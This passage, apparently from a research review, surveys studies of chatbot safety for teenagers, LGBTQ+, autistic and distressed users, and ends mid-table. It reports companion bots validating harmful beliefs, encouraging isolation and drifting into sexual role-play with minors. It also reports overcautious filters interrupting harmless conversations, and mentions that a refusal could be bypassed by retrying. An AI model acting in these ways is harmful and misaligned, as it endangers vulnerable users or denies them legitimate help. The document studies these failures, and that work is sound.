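Sometimes a chatbot identified a risk in its reasoning but then postponed or rejected a necessary step, nearly always because the simulated teenager had already refused help. The judge marked 68% of the replies in these cases as failures. Many surely were, but a real teenager who has said no twice might close the app at the third suggestion, and a simulation can't show how often that would happen.

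### Agreement that does harm

Suicide is an extreme case, and chatbots have had years of safety tuning for it. Juneja and Lomidze covered a wider range of problems in 1,674 exchanges with Replika. GPT-5 classified 90.9% of Replika's replies as supportive or mirroring, meaning that they validated or echoed what the user had said. Only 1.4% set a boundary or rejected something.

Overall, 15.2% of the replies were harmful. When a character expressed a harmful belief, such as that hunger proved self-discipline, 13.8% of Replika's supportive replies were harmful, compared with 71.8% when a character said they intended to do something dangerous.

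Rates also varied by condition, from 26.6% for the characters with eating disorders to 7.3% for those with anxiety. The rate was 14.5% for post-traumatic stress disorder, 11.6% for depression and 7.5% for the incel character. But each condition came with its own scenarios, so the differences partly reflect what the characters said to the chatbots. The characters with eating disorders asked for support in restricting food, while the anxious ones worried about mistakes at work. None of the anxiety scenarios produced a harmful reply.

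The results for depression fit the worry about companions and isolation. In the scenario about withdrawing from other people, 46.9% of Replika's replies were harmful, including "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Explicit suicidal intentions produced no harmful replies, so a safety setting that responded only to talk of suicide would have missed the harmful replies about withdrawal.

That last result seems to conflict with MIRROR-Eval, in which Replika did very badly with characters who had a suicide plan. But the two teams tested different versions of the app, and Liao and colleagues counted failures that a simple harmful-or-harmless label might miss. Juneja and Lomidze's figure for each depression scenario also comes from only about 30 replies. The two studies give no good reason to rely on Replika in a suicidal crisis.

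Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI with two ordinary romantic personas, avoiding the openly toxic ones. Of 1,586 replies, 35.7% were harmful, as were 34.6% of the supportive replies to harmful beliefs.

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers aged 14 to 16. As each one, Clark asked ten therapy and companion bots to explicitly endorse two dangerous or unwise ideas. The bots included ChatGPT and Gemini acting as therapists, the companion apps Replika and Nomi, therapist personas on Character.AI, and several products sold for mental health support.

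By Clark's count, the bots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, although the study's tables add up to 20. The results for each idea are more informative than the total.

| The teenager's idea | Bots that endorsed it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Stay in one's room for a month without human contact | 9 |
| Drop out of school during a manic episode | 4 |
| Join AI friends "in eternity" | 3 |
| Date a 24-year-old teacher | 3 |
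| Take a knife to school | 1 |
| Try cocaine | 0 |

The bots did well on subjects that filters and training cover directly, such as drugs and weapons. But nine of the ten approved a depressed 15-year-old's plan to talk only to AI friends for a month. They would probably also have encouraged the boy in the earlier example, who had stopped answering his friends. The three bots that supported joining AI friends in eternity may have failed to detect that the girl meant suicide.

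Nomi endorsed five of the six ideas, while ChatGPT and Gemini endorsed one each. But Clark alone played the teenagers, and the conversations included praise for the bots' helpfulness and pressure for a clear answer. The praise and pressure could have led the bots to endorse ideas they would not have endorsed in a shorter or less friendly exchange.

### Companion apps in adolescent health emergencies

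In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues compared 15 companion platforms with ten general-purpose assistants. One researcher played adolescents with suicidal thoughts, a recent sexual assault or a substance use problem, using standard prompts based on medical teaching cases. Two paediatricians, rather than a model, then rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

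| What the paediatricians found | Companion chatbots | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response | 22.2% | 83.3% |
| Recognised that the user needed more urgent care | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 11.1% | 73.3% |
| Highest rating for empathy | 42.2% | 93.3% |

The last row is surprising, since companion apps sell emotional connection. The paediatricians may have judged empathy partly by how seriously a reply treated the emergency. If so, a flirtatious or cheerful reply would have scored badly even if it was friendly.

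The companies' rules differed as well. All ten general-purpose assistants had a written policy on self-harm, compared with seven of the 15 companion platforms.

This study is small and its conversations date from 2025 or earlier, but it is a valuable check on MIRROR-Eval because its methods differ. A person played the users, doctors did the scoring, and none of the characters were Singaporean. The gap between companion apps and general-purpose chatbots still appeared, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of one simulator or one judge.

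### The advocacy groups' tests and what came after

Two earlier tests shaped the public argument. In one, Common Sense Media worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and similar products. In April 2025, its announcement *AI Companions Decoded* rated such companions an "unacceptable" risk for anyone under 18. Testers easily obtained sexual role-play, dangerous advice and claims that the companion was a real person. They also elicited racial stereotypes and found that companions defaulted to White, Western standards of beauty. The announcement gives no failure rates, so it shows that these failures could happen but not how often.

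That August, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of ChatGPT. Researchers posed as three 13-year-olds with problems involving self-harm, eating or drugs. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) reports that 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) were harmful. The Associated Press looked at some of the conversations, and PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports that ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then the harmful material. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT to urge people to seek help and was developing better ways to detect distress.

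Both groups campaign for stricter rules and chose scenarios likely to expose problems. Neither published a comparison with adult characters. The results describe products as they were in 2025, before OpenAI added several safeguards.

Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, who work for the helpline Crisis Text Line, reviewed these tests and later ones in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026). They conclude that newer chatbots respond much better when a simulated teenager says outright that they want to die, but are still poor at noticing hints scattered over several messages, which is how teenagers often disclose suicidal thoughts. Companion apps still do worse than general-purpose chatbots.

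The largest recent test supports most of that account. Mock and colleagues worked with 12 clinicians to write 106 situations for users aged 13 to 17, then ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. They used 22 safety criteria on matters such as indirect signs of suicide risk, unqualified diagnoses and emotional dependence. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the time without special instructions. The rate fell to 24.9% when a system prompt said that the user was a teenager and explained how to protect teenagers.

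That prompt worked unevenly. Failures on emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%, but most of the improvement was from failing the criterion to partly meeting it, and only about 18% of replies met it in full. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%, and the prompt did not make the model better at recognising those signs.

The researchers also replayed conversations from the same point, changing how the teenager behaved. When the teenager turned down outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the prompt and 1.6 points with it. When the teenager argued with a refusal, the chatbots became more likely to offer a mental health diagnosis, and the prompt barely reduced that effect. A stubborn or frightened teenager may therefore get less safe responses than a compliant teenager with the same problems.

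The overall rates of 43.3% and 24.9% can't be compared directly with the Center's 53%, because Mock and colleagues used a much stricter standard. They counted missing support as a failure, and a chatbot failed a criterion if it went wrong in any version of a situation. They also didn't repeat the Center's prompts, so the two tests can't show how much ChatGPT has improved. The differences between current models are clearer. Without the teen prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 62.4%.

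### How far to trust the scores

The weakest part of MIRROR-Eval is how its labels were checked. Six experts reviewed and largely approved the definitions of the behaviours, but they did not check whether GPT-5.4 had applied them correctly to the transcripts. Only four of the six accepted the original definition of "substituting professional care", which the researchers then revised. Yet in companion apps, that behaviour increased more than any other between the two stages, from 2.0 to 5.8 per conversation. If GPT-5.4 applied the label too freely, the companion apps' totals would be considerably inflated, though probably not enough to erase the gap.

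Juneja and Lomidze checked their judge against human labels on 250 exchanges, and it agreed on 86.8% of them. But harmful replies were so rare that, if the sample had the same share of them as the whole set, a judge that called everything harmless would have been right about 85% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore little help in estimating how many harmful replies the judge missed or how many harmless ones it labelled harmful.

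People disagree about these replies too. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared its model judge with 27 clinicians. The correlation was 0.49 between the judge and a clinician, and only 0.41 between two clinicians. A model judge may be about as reliable as one clinician, which is less reliable than its precise-looking scores suggest.

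*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports two further problems from tests of chatbots in Mexican Spanish. On ten of 19 measures, the judge gave noticeably higher marks under a general scoring guide than under a strict checklist. The same chatbot could also get 2 out of 10 for handling a crisis in one run and 10 in an identical rerun. Ten conversations per combination, as in MIRROR-Eval, are much better than one, but the widow's figure of 33.4 could still change substantially in a repeat.

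Liao and colleagues adapted the characters' language and family circumstances to Singapore, and included Singlish, the country's colloquial English. If companion apps understand Singlish less well than the large general-purpose chatbots do, that could explain some of the gap between them. The American study by Brewster and colleagues makes it unlikely that language explains the whole gap.

All these tests also look for failures. Weilnhammer and colleagues instructed their simulated users to try to provoke a safety failure, and each conversation could end as soon as one occurred. The failure rates show how products behave under strain, not how often ordinary users come to harm. Hardly any of the tests would detect over-restriction. In MIRROR-Eval, a chatbot that answered every message with a helpline number could have shown almost no harmful behaviours.

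### Unequal users or unequal products

MIRROR-Eval is much stronger evidence of a difference between products than between groups. Every product was tested with the same six characters, and the products' averages ranged from 1.4 to 17.4 harmful behaviours, a more than twelvefold difference. With both stages combined, the gap between the best- and worst-treated characters was less than twofold in either kind of product. In the later stage alone, the gap for companion apps was wider, from 8.9 to 29.2, but the characters in that stage had different stories as well as different ages, and one character per age group can't represent everyone of that age.

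The studies of adolescents by Clark, Brewster and colleagues, and Mock and colleagues show that many products are unsafe for teenagers. Because the studies included no adults, they can't show whether those products would have been any safer for a 40-year-old with the same problem.

Weilnhammer and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison of users. They gave simulated adults one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis, mania or depression, and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. These characters had 810 conversations with nine chatbots. In separate control conversations, psychologically healthy characters pursued the same six aims. The judge found more concerning behaviour towards the vulnerable characters than towards the healthy ones. The chatbots' behaviour scored worst and deteriorated fastest in conversations with characters who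 had psychosis or mania.

This is good evidence that the same chatbot can be riskier for some users than for others. It does not show how much of the difference arises because the chatbot treats those users differently, and how much because the same treatment affects them differently. If a chatbot encourages a healthy man's business idea and a manic man's in the same words, the judge should rate the second reply as worse. If the chatbot is also more agreeable to the manic man, the score combines both differences.

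The gap between users also depended on the product. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 on a scale where 1 means no concerning behaviour, so its scores could hardly differ between characters. The Grok models' scores were also fairly consistent across characters, but they were poor. Scores for GPT-5 and the Gemini models varied more with the user. These were 2025 models tested through their APIs, but the results show that a chatbot can be safe for very different people without knowing who they are.

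None of these studies compared otherwise identical characters who differed in race, sexuality or disability. Chacón Sartori's characters included indigenous, deported and disabled people, but the published results compare only the chatbots. Mock and colleagues leave the study of young people with marginalised identities to future work.

Adding such characters is difficult. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes another simulated-user test, warns that language models may play stereotypes, particularly of people with several marginalised identities. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, measured a related problem by having four models fill in 28,800 sets of psychiatric questionnaires as people from different groups. Individual answers looked believable, but taken together they showed far too much depression, and two of the models flattened or reversed real differences between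 racial groups. There was no national benchmark for transgender people to compare the answers with. If a chatbot gave a simulated transgender teenager worse replies, researchers would need to rule out that the simulator had written a more desperate character.

If some chatbots are less safe than others, groups that use the less safe ones more can be harmed more, even if each chatbot treats all its users alike. In Internet Matters' 2025 survey, children with additional needs were nearly three times as likely as other children to have used Character.AI, so a larger share of them would have been exposed to its replies, even if those replies were equally bad for everyone. Making the product safer for all its users would remedy that part of the inequality without requiring any information about who they are.

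## What users say in interviews, surveys and forums

Unlike simulated teenagers, real users can feel ashamed when a chatbot changes the subject, or delete the app and never tell anyone. Many have described their experiences in interviews, survey comments and posts on Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums called subreddits.

Users' accounts are most useful for showing how a harm comes about. For example, a user may explain that she stopped mentioning her moods after her companion replied with a helpline, which a tester counting helpline replies would miss. Users also report harms that nobody had thought to test for, and describe features that both help and hurt the same person. Their accounts are a poor guide to how common anything is, because people choose whether to post or volunteer, and those with strong feelings are probably more likely to. Nor can these accounts establish causes,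 since someone whose depression lifted after months with a companion may sincerely but mistakenly credit the companion.

### LGBTQ+ adults who hold back

Hobbs and colleagues recruited their 73 respondents in August and September 2026 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. In the survey, they described 15 situations in which someone might ask a chatbot about mental health, sexual and gender health, or relationships, and asked respondents whether they had done so.

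On average across the 15 situations, the 60 LGBTQ+ respondents were 8.5 percentage points less likely than the other 13 to have used a chatbot. The 95% credible interval ran from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely. A gap is therefore probable, but its size is very uncertain because the comparison group had only 13 people. The gap was clearest for relationship advice.

LGBTQ+ people can use chatbots less on average even if some of them, such as the respondents with nobody else to turn to, depend on chatbots heavily. Respondents with supportive friends, partners or relatives often said they preferred to ask those people.

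Privacy led some respondents to confide in chatbots and others to hold back. Some who had not come out valued chatbots because they could not gossip. One, while still closeted, had asked a chatbot how sexual orientation might change after a gender transition. Another respondent liked chatbots in general but would not mention his gender or sexuality to one, because he feared that a government trying to track transgender people might get hold of the record. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the closeted users who benefit most from confiding privately in a chatbot would also be harmed most by a leak.

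Several respondents thought chatbots were less biased about gender and sexuality than the people around them. They may well have been right, but they probably still underestimated the chatbots' bias, since the paired tests found that chatbots sometimes blame a person's distress on their identity without any reason to.

Respondents also disagreed about flattery. A non-binary transgender respondent wanted affirmation from a chatbot because looking for it elsewhere could be disheartening and could mean meeting transphobia, even among LGBTQ+ people. A bisexual, non-binary respondent worried that a chatbot which only agrees could lead people into danger. Making a model less agreeable for everyone would please the second respondent but might deprive the first of affirmation.

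### When a chatbot assumes a supportive home

Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 LGBTQ+ and 13 non-LGBTQ+ American adults for *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots*. They recruited through subreddits about chatbot products and accepted only people who used a chatbot at least weekly, so they were unlikely to find the reluctance that appeared in the later survey. Their study is more informative about what happens once someone relies on a chatbot.

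Ten of the LGBTQ+ interviewees used chatbots to practise difficult social situations, which none of the straight interviewees reported doing. One woman rehearsed coming out as a lesbian to her brother, with the chatbot playing him. Her real brother took the news well, as the simulated one had, but afterwards she thought she had been lucky and called it "risky" to expect a real person to react like the chatbot.

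The chatbot had no information about how her brother would behave. A model asked to play a brother produces a plausible one, who will probably be supportive if the model was trained to be supportive. Ma, Mei and colleagues found more generally that chatbots responded as if users lived among people who accepted them. When a gay man said that colleagues had stopped inviting him to lunch because of his sexuality, a chatbot told him to quit his job and try to improve himself, without taking into account whether he could afford to quit.

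Advice to come out can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a chatbot tells two people that honesty will bring them closer to their parents. One is a 30-year-old woman who rents her own flat and whose sister already knows. If her parents react badly, she may have a painful evening and a difficult year. The other is a 16-year-old boy whose father has said he would throw out a gay son. He could lose his home and the support of the adults who pay for his food, schooling and medical care.

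The advice is equally kind in both cases, but its safety depends on how the parents will react and how much the person relies on them. Neither fact appears in the question "Should I tell my parents?" The boy also cannot take the news back once his father has heard it. Yet a rule that chatbots must never encourage anyone to come out would deny the woman encouragement she may have wanted for years. A chatbot would have to find out about the person's home before it could give either of them good advice.

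Fifteen of the 18 LGBTQ+ interviewees were dissatisfied with the lack of personalisation in chatbots' replies, compared with five of the 13 straight interviewees. Some straight interviewees liked choosing from a long list of general suggestions. The researchers may have widened this gap by asking only the LGBTQ+ participants how well chatbots dealt with their identity.

The chatbots in these interviews are several generations old, and current ones may ask more questions before giving advice. But in the 2026 tests with children's questions, some chatbots still gave answers that assumed the child had a safe family.

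### Teenagers' attachments, and characters that turn sexual

Namvarpour and colleagues studied what teenagers write about companions without being prompted by researchers. They collected 895,600 posts from 260 subreddits, searched them for signs of overreliance, and used GPT-4o-mini to pick out posts that seemed to come from someone aged 13 to 17. They sorted the resulting 17,053 quotations, from 3,930 posts, into themes and paraphrased them to protect the writers.

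In a check of 1,000 posts, the model was correct about 95% of the time when it labelled a post as a teenager's, but it missed roughly a quarter of teenagers' posts. Nobody verified the writers' ages. The search also favoured posts that combined attachment with distress, so the collection can't show what share of teenagers are distressed.

Many of the writers described benefits. One tried out different pronouns with a chatbot, found it less awkward than trying them with a person, and realised that their assigned gender did not fit. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt.

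Others described how their attachment grew stronger. Some characters acted upset when a user mentioned going away for a while. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Another was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. A third kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. Testing replies one at a time would miss all of this, since a line such as "I'll miss you" looks harmless on its own.

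About a fifth of the posts in the collection mentioned characters that turned to romantic, sexual or stereotyped behaviour against the user's wishes. One user set up a character as a parent, and it kept making the relationship sexual. Another user told a character that they were underage, and it carried on with sexual language and unwanted touching in the story. Some users resorted to editing the chatbot's messages.

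For LGBTQ+ users, this drift could also contradict the identity they had stated. A male character made advances to a user's female character who was interested only in women. Another chatbot kept describing body parts that a persona did not have, although the user had specified the persona's gender and pronouns. If a model falls back on straight, cisgender romance when it stops following its instructions, straight and cisgender users will notice the error far less often. The same default would then affect groups of users differently, and the audits of advice described earlier did not test for this.

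Adults also encounter unwanted sexual content, and an age limit would not protect them. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 adults for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, all of whom had used companions for between four months and five years. One had been using a companion on the app Nomi to work through emotions when it began displaying a sexual fetish. The user tried every fix that other users recommended, and deleted the companion after two or three weeks. Another participant had lasting nightmares after companions brought up sexual violence without warning.

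Teenagers had mixed views about age restrictions. Some in the Reddit collection supported rules to keep sexual material away from minors but objected to losing everything else. One wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health until it shut out users of their age. Another, afraid of hackers and of being identified, left a platform that asked for a face scan.

### What parents do not see

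Parents decide much of what happens when a teenager's companion use comes to light, and they seem to see that use differently from teenagers. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts from two subreddits for teenagers with 139 from six subreddits for parents, all written between January 2023 and July 2026. A language model labelled each post for the uses, risks and benefits it mentioned, and the researchers checked its labels on 100 posts against labels that two people had agreed on.

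| What the post mentioned | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues think the differences depend on what a parent can notice from outside the conversation. Parents can easily see hours of late-night use, so they worry about dependence nearly as often as teenagers do. Explicit messages are also easy to spot in a chat log. But a conversation about a quarrel with a friend looks like any other chat, and a parent who scrolls past it may not realise that the chatbot has become the child's main confidant.

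That explanation is convincing for emotional support but probably incomplete for sexual content. A quarter of the teenagers' posts mentioned romantic or sexual use, but only 6% treated sexual content as a risk. Many teenagers evidently know about it and don't consider it dangerous.

Teenagers' posts may also give a distorted picture. In the study of what young people typed, sexual role-play was far more frequent than requests for support. Teenagers may prefer not to discuss sexual role-play in public, and parents may overlook the support.

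The figures for parents are also weak evidence. Only seven of the parents' posts mentioned emotional support as a benefit, some posts concerned young children, and people tend to post on parenting forums after something has gone wrong.

Parents most often described restricting use (39%) or supervising it (37%), usually by reading the chat logs. Only 3% had joined in a conversation with the chatbot. A parent who finds sexual messages and deletes the app may unknowingly remove the one place where the child talks about being lonely. Reading the logs can also put some teenagers at risk. If the young person who tried out new pronouns had hostile parents, those parents could find out while searching for explicit messages.

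Some harms appeared only in the teenagers' posts. Teenagers complained, for instance, that chatbots endorsed ideal waist sizes and body shapes. Parents did not mention this, although concern about body ideals is a known risk factor for eating disorders.

### Relief from masking, and more of it

When parents in that study described companions as good for a child's social life, they were nearly always writing about young or neurodivergent children. Neurodivergent adults describe similar benefits for themselves.

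Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 posts about ChatGPT from people on Reddit, X and Tumblr who identified themselves as autistic. Many of these people found it restful to talk to something that would not take offence at a blunt reply. With other people they often had to mask, or suppress autistic traits to fit in. One person, overwhelmed at a public swimming pool, typed a few words asking ChatGPT for help and got help that worked. Another took difficult emotions to ChatGPT partly to avoid overburdening loved ones.

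ChatGPT spared autistic users from masking in private, but it could also make masking worse by automating it at work. Some users had it turn blunt drafts into polite office emails, which saved them effort and probably prevented some arguments. One user came to depend on this so heavily that they could not send an email without it. This user felt that algorithms were dealing with people through them, and called this the "ultimate masking".

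ChatGPT's tendency to agree with users also had both benefits and risks. In one post, a user described having ChatGPT produce a questionnaire based on diagnostic criteria and came away certain of being autistic. Ma, Zhang and colleagues count this as a benefit because it validated the user's identity. But they also list ChatGPT's readiness to agree as a risk, and quote another user who warned against relying on it for this kind of self-diagnosis. The post can't show whether the first user is autistic, so it's unclear whether ChatGPT helped or misled them. Some people may also have entered the sample because a chatbot had told them that they were autistic.

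The researchers describe the danger as reinforcing delusional thinking. That description is stronger than most of the posts they quote, which mostly warn other users rather than describe anyone's delusions.

Users also try to fix settings that don't suit them. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) describes earlier research in which neurodivergent people found the default replies too neurotypical and wrote their preferences and neurotype into the chatbot's instructions. This may get them plainer answers, but it could also change the advice they get in ways they can't see. In tests by Wohn and colleagues, telling a model that the user was autistic made it much more likely to advise turning down a social invitation. Asking for a direct style without naming a diagnosis might avoid this, but Wohn and colleagues did not test that.

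### When the safety system steps in

Tests for dangerous replies mostly miss over-restriction, but users notice it. One user whom Eom and colleagues interviewed had been talking to ChatGPT about a feeling when the safety system took over. The tone of the reply changed and a blue badge appeared beneath it. The user felt "stigmatized just for having a feeling", and punished by a product they were paying for. They filed a complaint against OpenAI under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a law against disability discrimination, and said the company had not replied more than a month later.

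This account shows how a protective reply can do harm even when its content is sensible. The user objected less to the words than to the sudden change of manner and the visible label, and a scoring guide that checks for helpline numbers would not penalise either. The complaint does not establish that OpenAI discriminated against anyone. Without the message that triggered the switch, an outsider can't judge whether the system overreacted or correctly spotted a person in danger.

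The same user called the wider pattern "digital redlining", after the practice of refusing services to certain neighbourhoods. In this view, people who bring up sensitive subjects are pushed into increasingly restricted conversations. This is plausible, because a filter that applies one rule to everyone can still interrupt some people far more often if trauma, illness or disability is part of their daily life and so comes up often when they talk. Twenty interviews can't show whether disabled people are interrupted more often, and only the companies have the records that could.

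Other interviewees had similar complaints. One said filters had interrupted a harmless conversation about female sexual health. Another preferred Gemini's approach, which showed a medical or legal caution in a fixed banner while the chatbot carried on in the same tone.

The restrictions could also be easy to get round. One interviewee found that a refused request would often succeed if they pressed retry four or five times. A filter like that does little to stop people who keep trying, who may include the users at greatest risk, while still inconveniencing those who accept a refusal.

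Few interviewees wanted no safeguards at all. One supported intervention when a user was at risk of suicide, but not guardrails that removed the companion's personality. Eom and colleagues recruited the interviewees from subreddits for companion users, so most had a relationship with a companion that they wanted to keep. People who had been helped by a safety message, or who had quit after a frightening experience, were much less likely to be in the sample.

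### Losing a familiar model

A company can also disrupt a relationship by replacing the model, regardless of what the user has said. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, one interviewee, a therapist, felt as if the companion was "being ripped out of my arms". Another found the new model cold, and the shock made them realise how dependent they had become.

*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) includes the account of a neurodivergent person who was recovering from childhood trauma and had come to call ChatGPT "mom". When an update changed ChatGPT's replies, this person lost the support they had been rebuilding their life around.

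Teenagers describe similar losses. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, one writer woke to find a companion site offline and had a panic attack. Another felt that the character was dead after an update, and a third missed a character's wording, emojis and excited punctuation. Some users copied old conversations into a new account to keep a character going. But one said that the same character rebuilt on another service would not feel like the companion they had known, so letting users transfer their data may only partly solve the problem.

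*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and posts from a Reddit community to study people with AI partners and friends, mainly on general-purpose chatbots. Participants found model changes and new guardrails more disruptive than the opinions of their friends or the public. The interviewees and survey respondents had chosen to take part in research about these relationships, and many ChatGPT users no doubt barely noticed the switch from GPT-4o. One update can therefore have very unequal effects. The person who called GPT-4o "mom" lost a main source of support, while someone who used it to tidy up spreadsheets had to get used to a new tool.

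These accounts are good evidence that suddenly withdrawing a model can hurt people. They don't show that keeping it would have been better for them, because people can sincerely grieve for a companion that was limiting their lives. OpenAI had itself described GPT-4o as "overly flattering or agreeable", and the warmth that users missed may have been hard to separate from the flattery.

The researchers interviewed each person only once, between October and December 2025, within five months of the change. Without follow-up interviews, they could not learn whether by the following summer some had grown closer to friends or found a therapist, or whether others had moved to a companion app with weaker safeguards.

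## Experiments and follow-up studies with users

One-time surveys can't show whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier or lonely people use chatbots more. Random assignment and repeated measurement can help.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots or to none. Each group then starts with about the same share of lonely people, so if the groups differ at the end, the chatbots are probably the reason. In a longitudinal study, researchers question people several times without changing how they use chatbots. If distress in March predicts heavier chatbot use by September, but heavier use in March doesn't predict more distress by September, the distress probably came first. This evidence is weaker than a trial's because something else, such as parents divorcing, could cause both the distress and the heavier use.

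### A month of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials, run by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The trial excluded minors, and participants were about 40 on average.

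By the end, participants were very slightly less lonely on average, but they socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the change of season could explain both results.

The type of chatbot made little difference. For the same amount of use, people who used either of the two voices scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than text users on a 1-to-4 scale of loneliness. They scored 0.07 to 0.11 points lower on a 1-to-5 scale of emotional dependence, meaning distress at being without the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than open-ended ones did.

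People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so random assignment doesn't show that longer use caused these outcomes. Someone having a bad month might both talk for longer and become lonelier.

The effects also varied with how people were doing at the start. Personal conversations further reduced socialising among people who already did little of it. But among people who were already dependent on the chatbot after the first week, personal conversations and the expressive voice both reduced dependence. People who had used companion apps before the trial tended to become more dependent on ChatGPT, and those who attach strongly to others tended to become lonelier. Fang and colleagues regard these last two links as preliminary,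 and examined so many characteristics that some links could be due to chance.

Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 were in the final analysis. If people who found the conversations upsetting were more likely to drop out, the trial would have missed some of the harm.

### Comparisons with word games and strangers

Other trials included people who did not talk to a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 62% of respondents from the word-game group said they had kept playing, while 22% of those from the Replika group said they had kept chatting. Replika was evidently not very habit-forming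 for people who had not sought out a companion.

The researchers also tested whether Replika had stronger effects on vulnerable people. They divided the 78 Replika users who finished the trial into 31 with signs of vulnerability, such as loneliness, low self-esteem and mental health problems, and 47 others. Both subgroups reported effects of similar strength on their social lives. But the subgroups were small, and the measure did not distinguish good effects from bad ones, so their scores could have been the same even if Replika had helped one subgroup and harmed the other.

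The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial at the university with 296 students in their first semester, a time when many people are lonely. Every day for two weeks, each student texted an unfamiliar fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell only among those who texted another student. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a drop of around 9%.

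Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after writing in the journal. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that students may have missed the chance to give support as well as receive it.

This result is compatible with an earlier experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), in which people were less lonely after chatting with a companion than just before. A chat can make someone feel better for an evening without making them less lonely two weeks later. The drop in loneliness after each chat also generally shrank over the earlier experiment's seven days.

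### What a friendlier chatbot does to adults

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot's manner affects how attached people become to it. They made five versions of one language model, ranging from cold and formal to openly eager for a relationship. They varied its manner with a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. About 2,000 British adults, representative of the population in age, gender and race, each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

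People who had a friendly version were sadder when each week's conversations ended than people who had a cold one, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But the friendly versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points at the start to 4 at the end. After four weeks, there was no detectable difference in emotional or social health between the two groups.

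Attachment was strongest with the moderately friendly version, not the friendliest. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from the unmodified model to the moderately friendly one.

About 23% of participants in Kirk and colleagues' study came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from research on addiction. The researchers estimate that for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly version, rather than politics with a cold one, one more would develop this pattern. It may be an early sign of dependence, but it falls well short of addiction, and the study found no measurable harm to participants' mental health.

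Talking about feelings did not help either. People assigned to emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics. Compared with a separate group who had only one session, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had not changed. People were not randomly assigned to one session or a month of them, but the comparison suggests that the emotional conversations did no harm and simply lacked the benefit of the political ones.

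### Which style young adolescents prefer

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) studied how adolescents respond to a chatbot's style. They recruited 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. The participants read two short conversations rather than talking to a chatbot themselves. In both, a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encourages the student to raise the problem with the group. One chatbot is warm and tells the student that it cares and will always be there to listen. The other states that AI has no feelings and talks about what students in general experience.

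Among the adolescents, 67% preferred the warm style, 14% preferred the machine-like one and 19% liked both equally, excluding those who wanted neither chatbot or were unsure. Parents also favoured the warm style, but less strongly (53% against 29%). The adolescents found the warm chatbot more humanlike and trustworthy, and felt emotionally closer to it.

The researchers also measured the adolescents' relationships and distress. The scales below have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the reference population.

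| | Preferred the warm style | Preferred the machine-like style |
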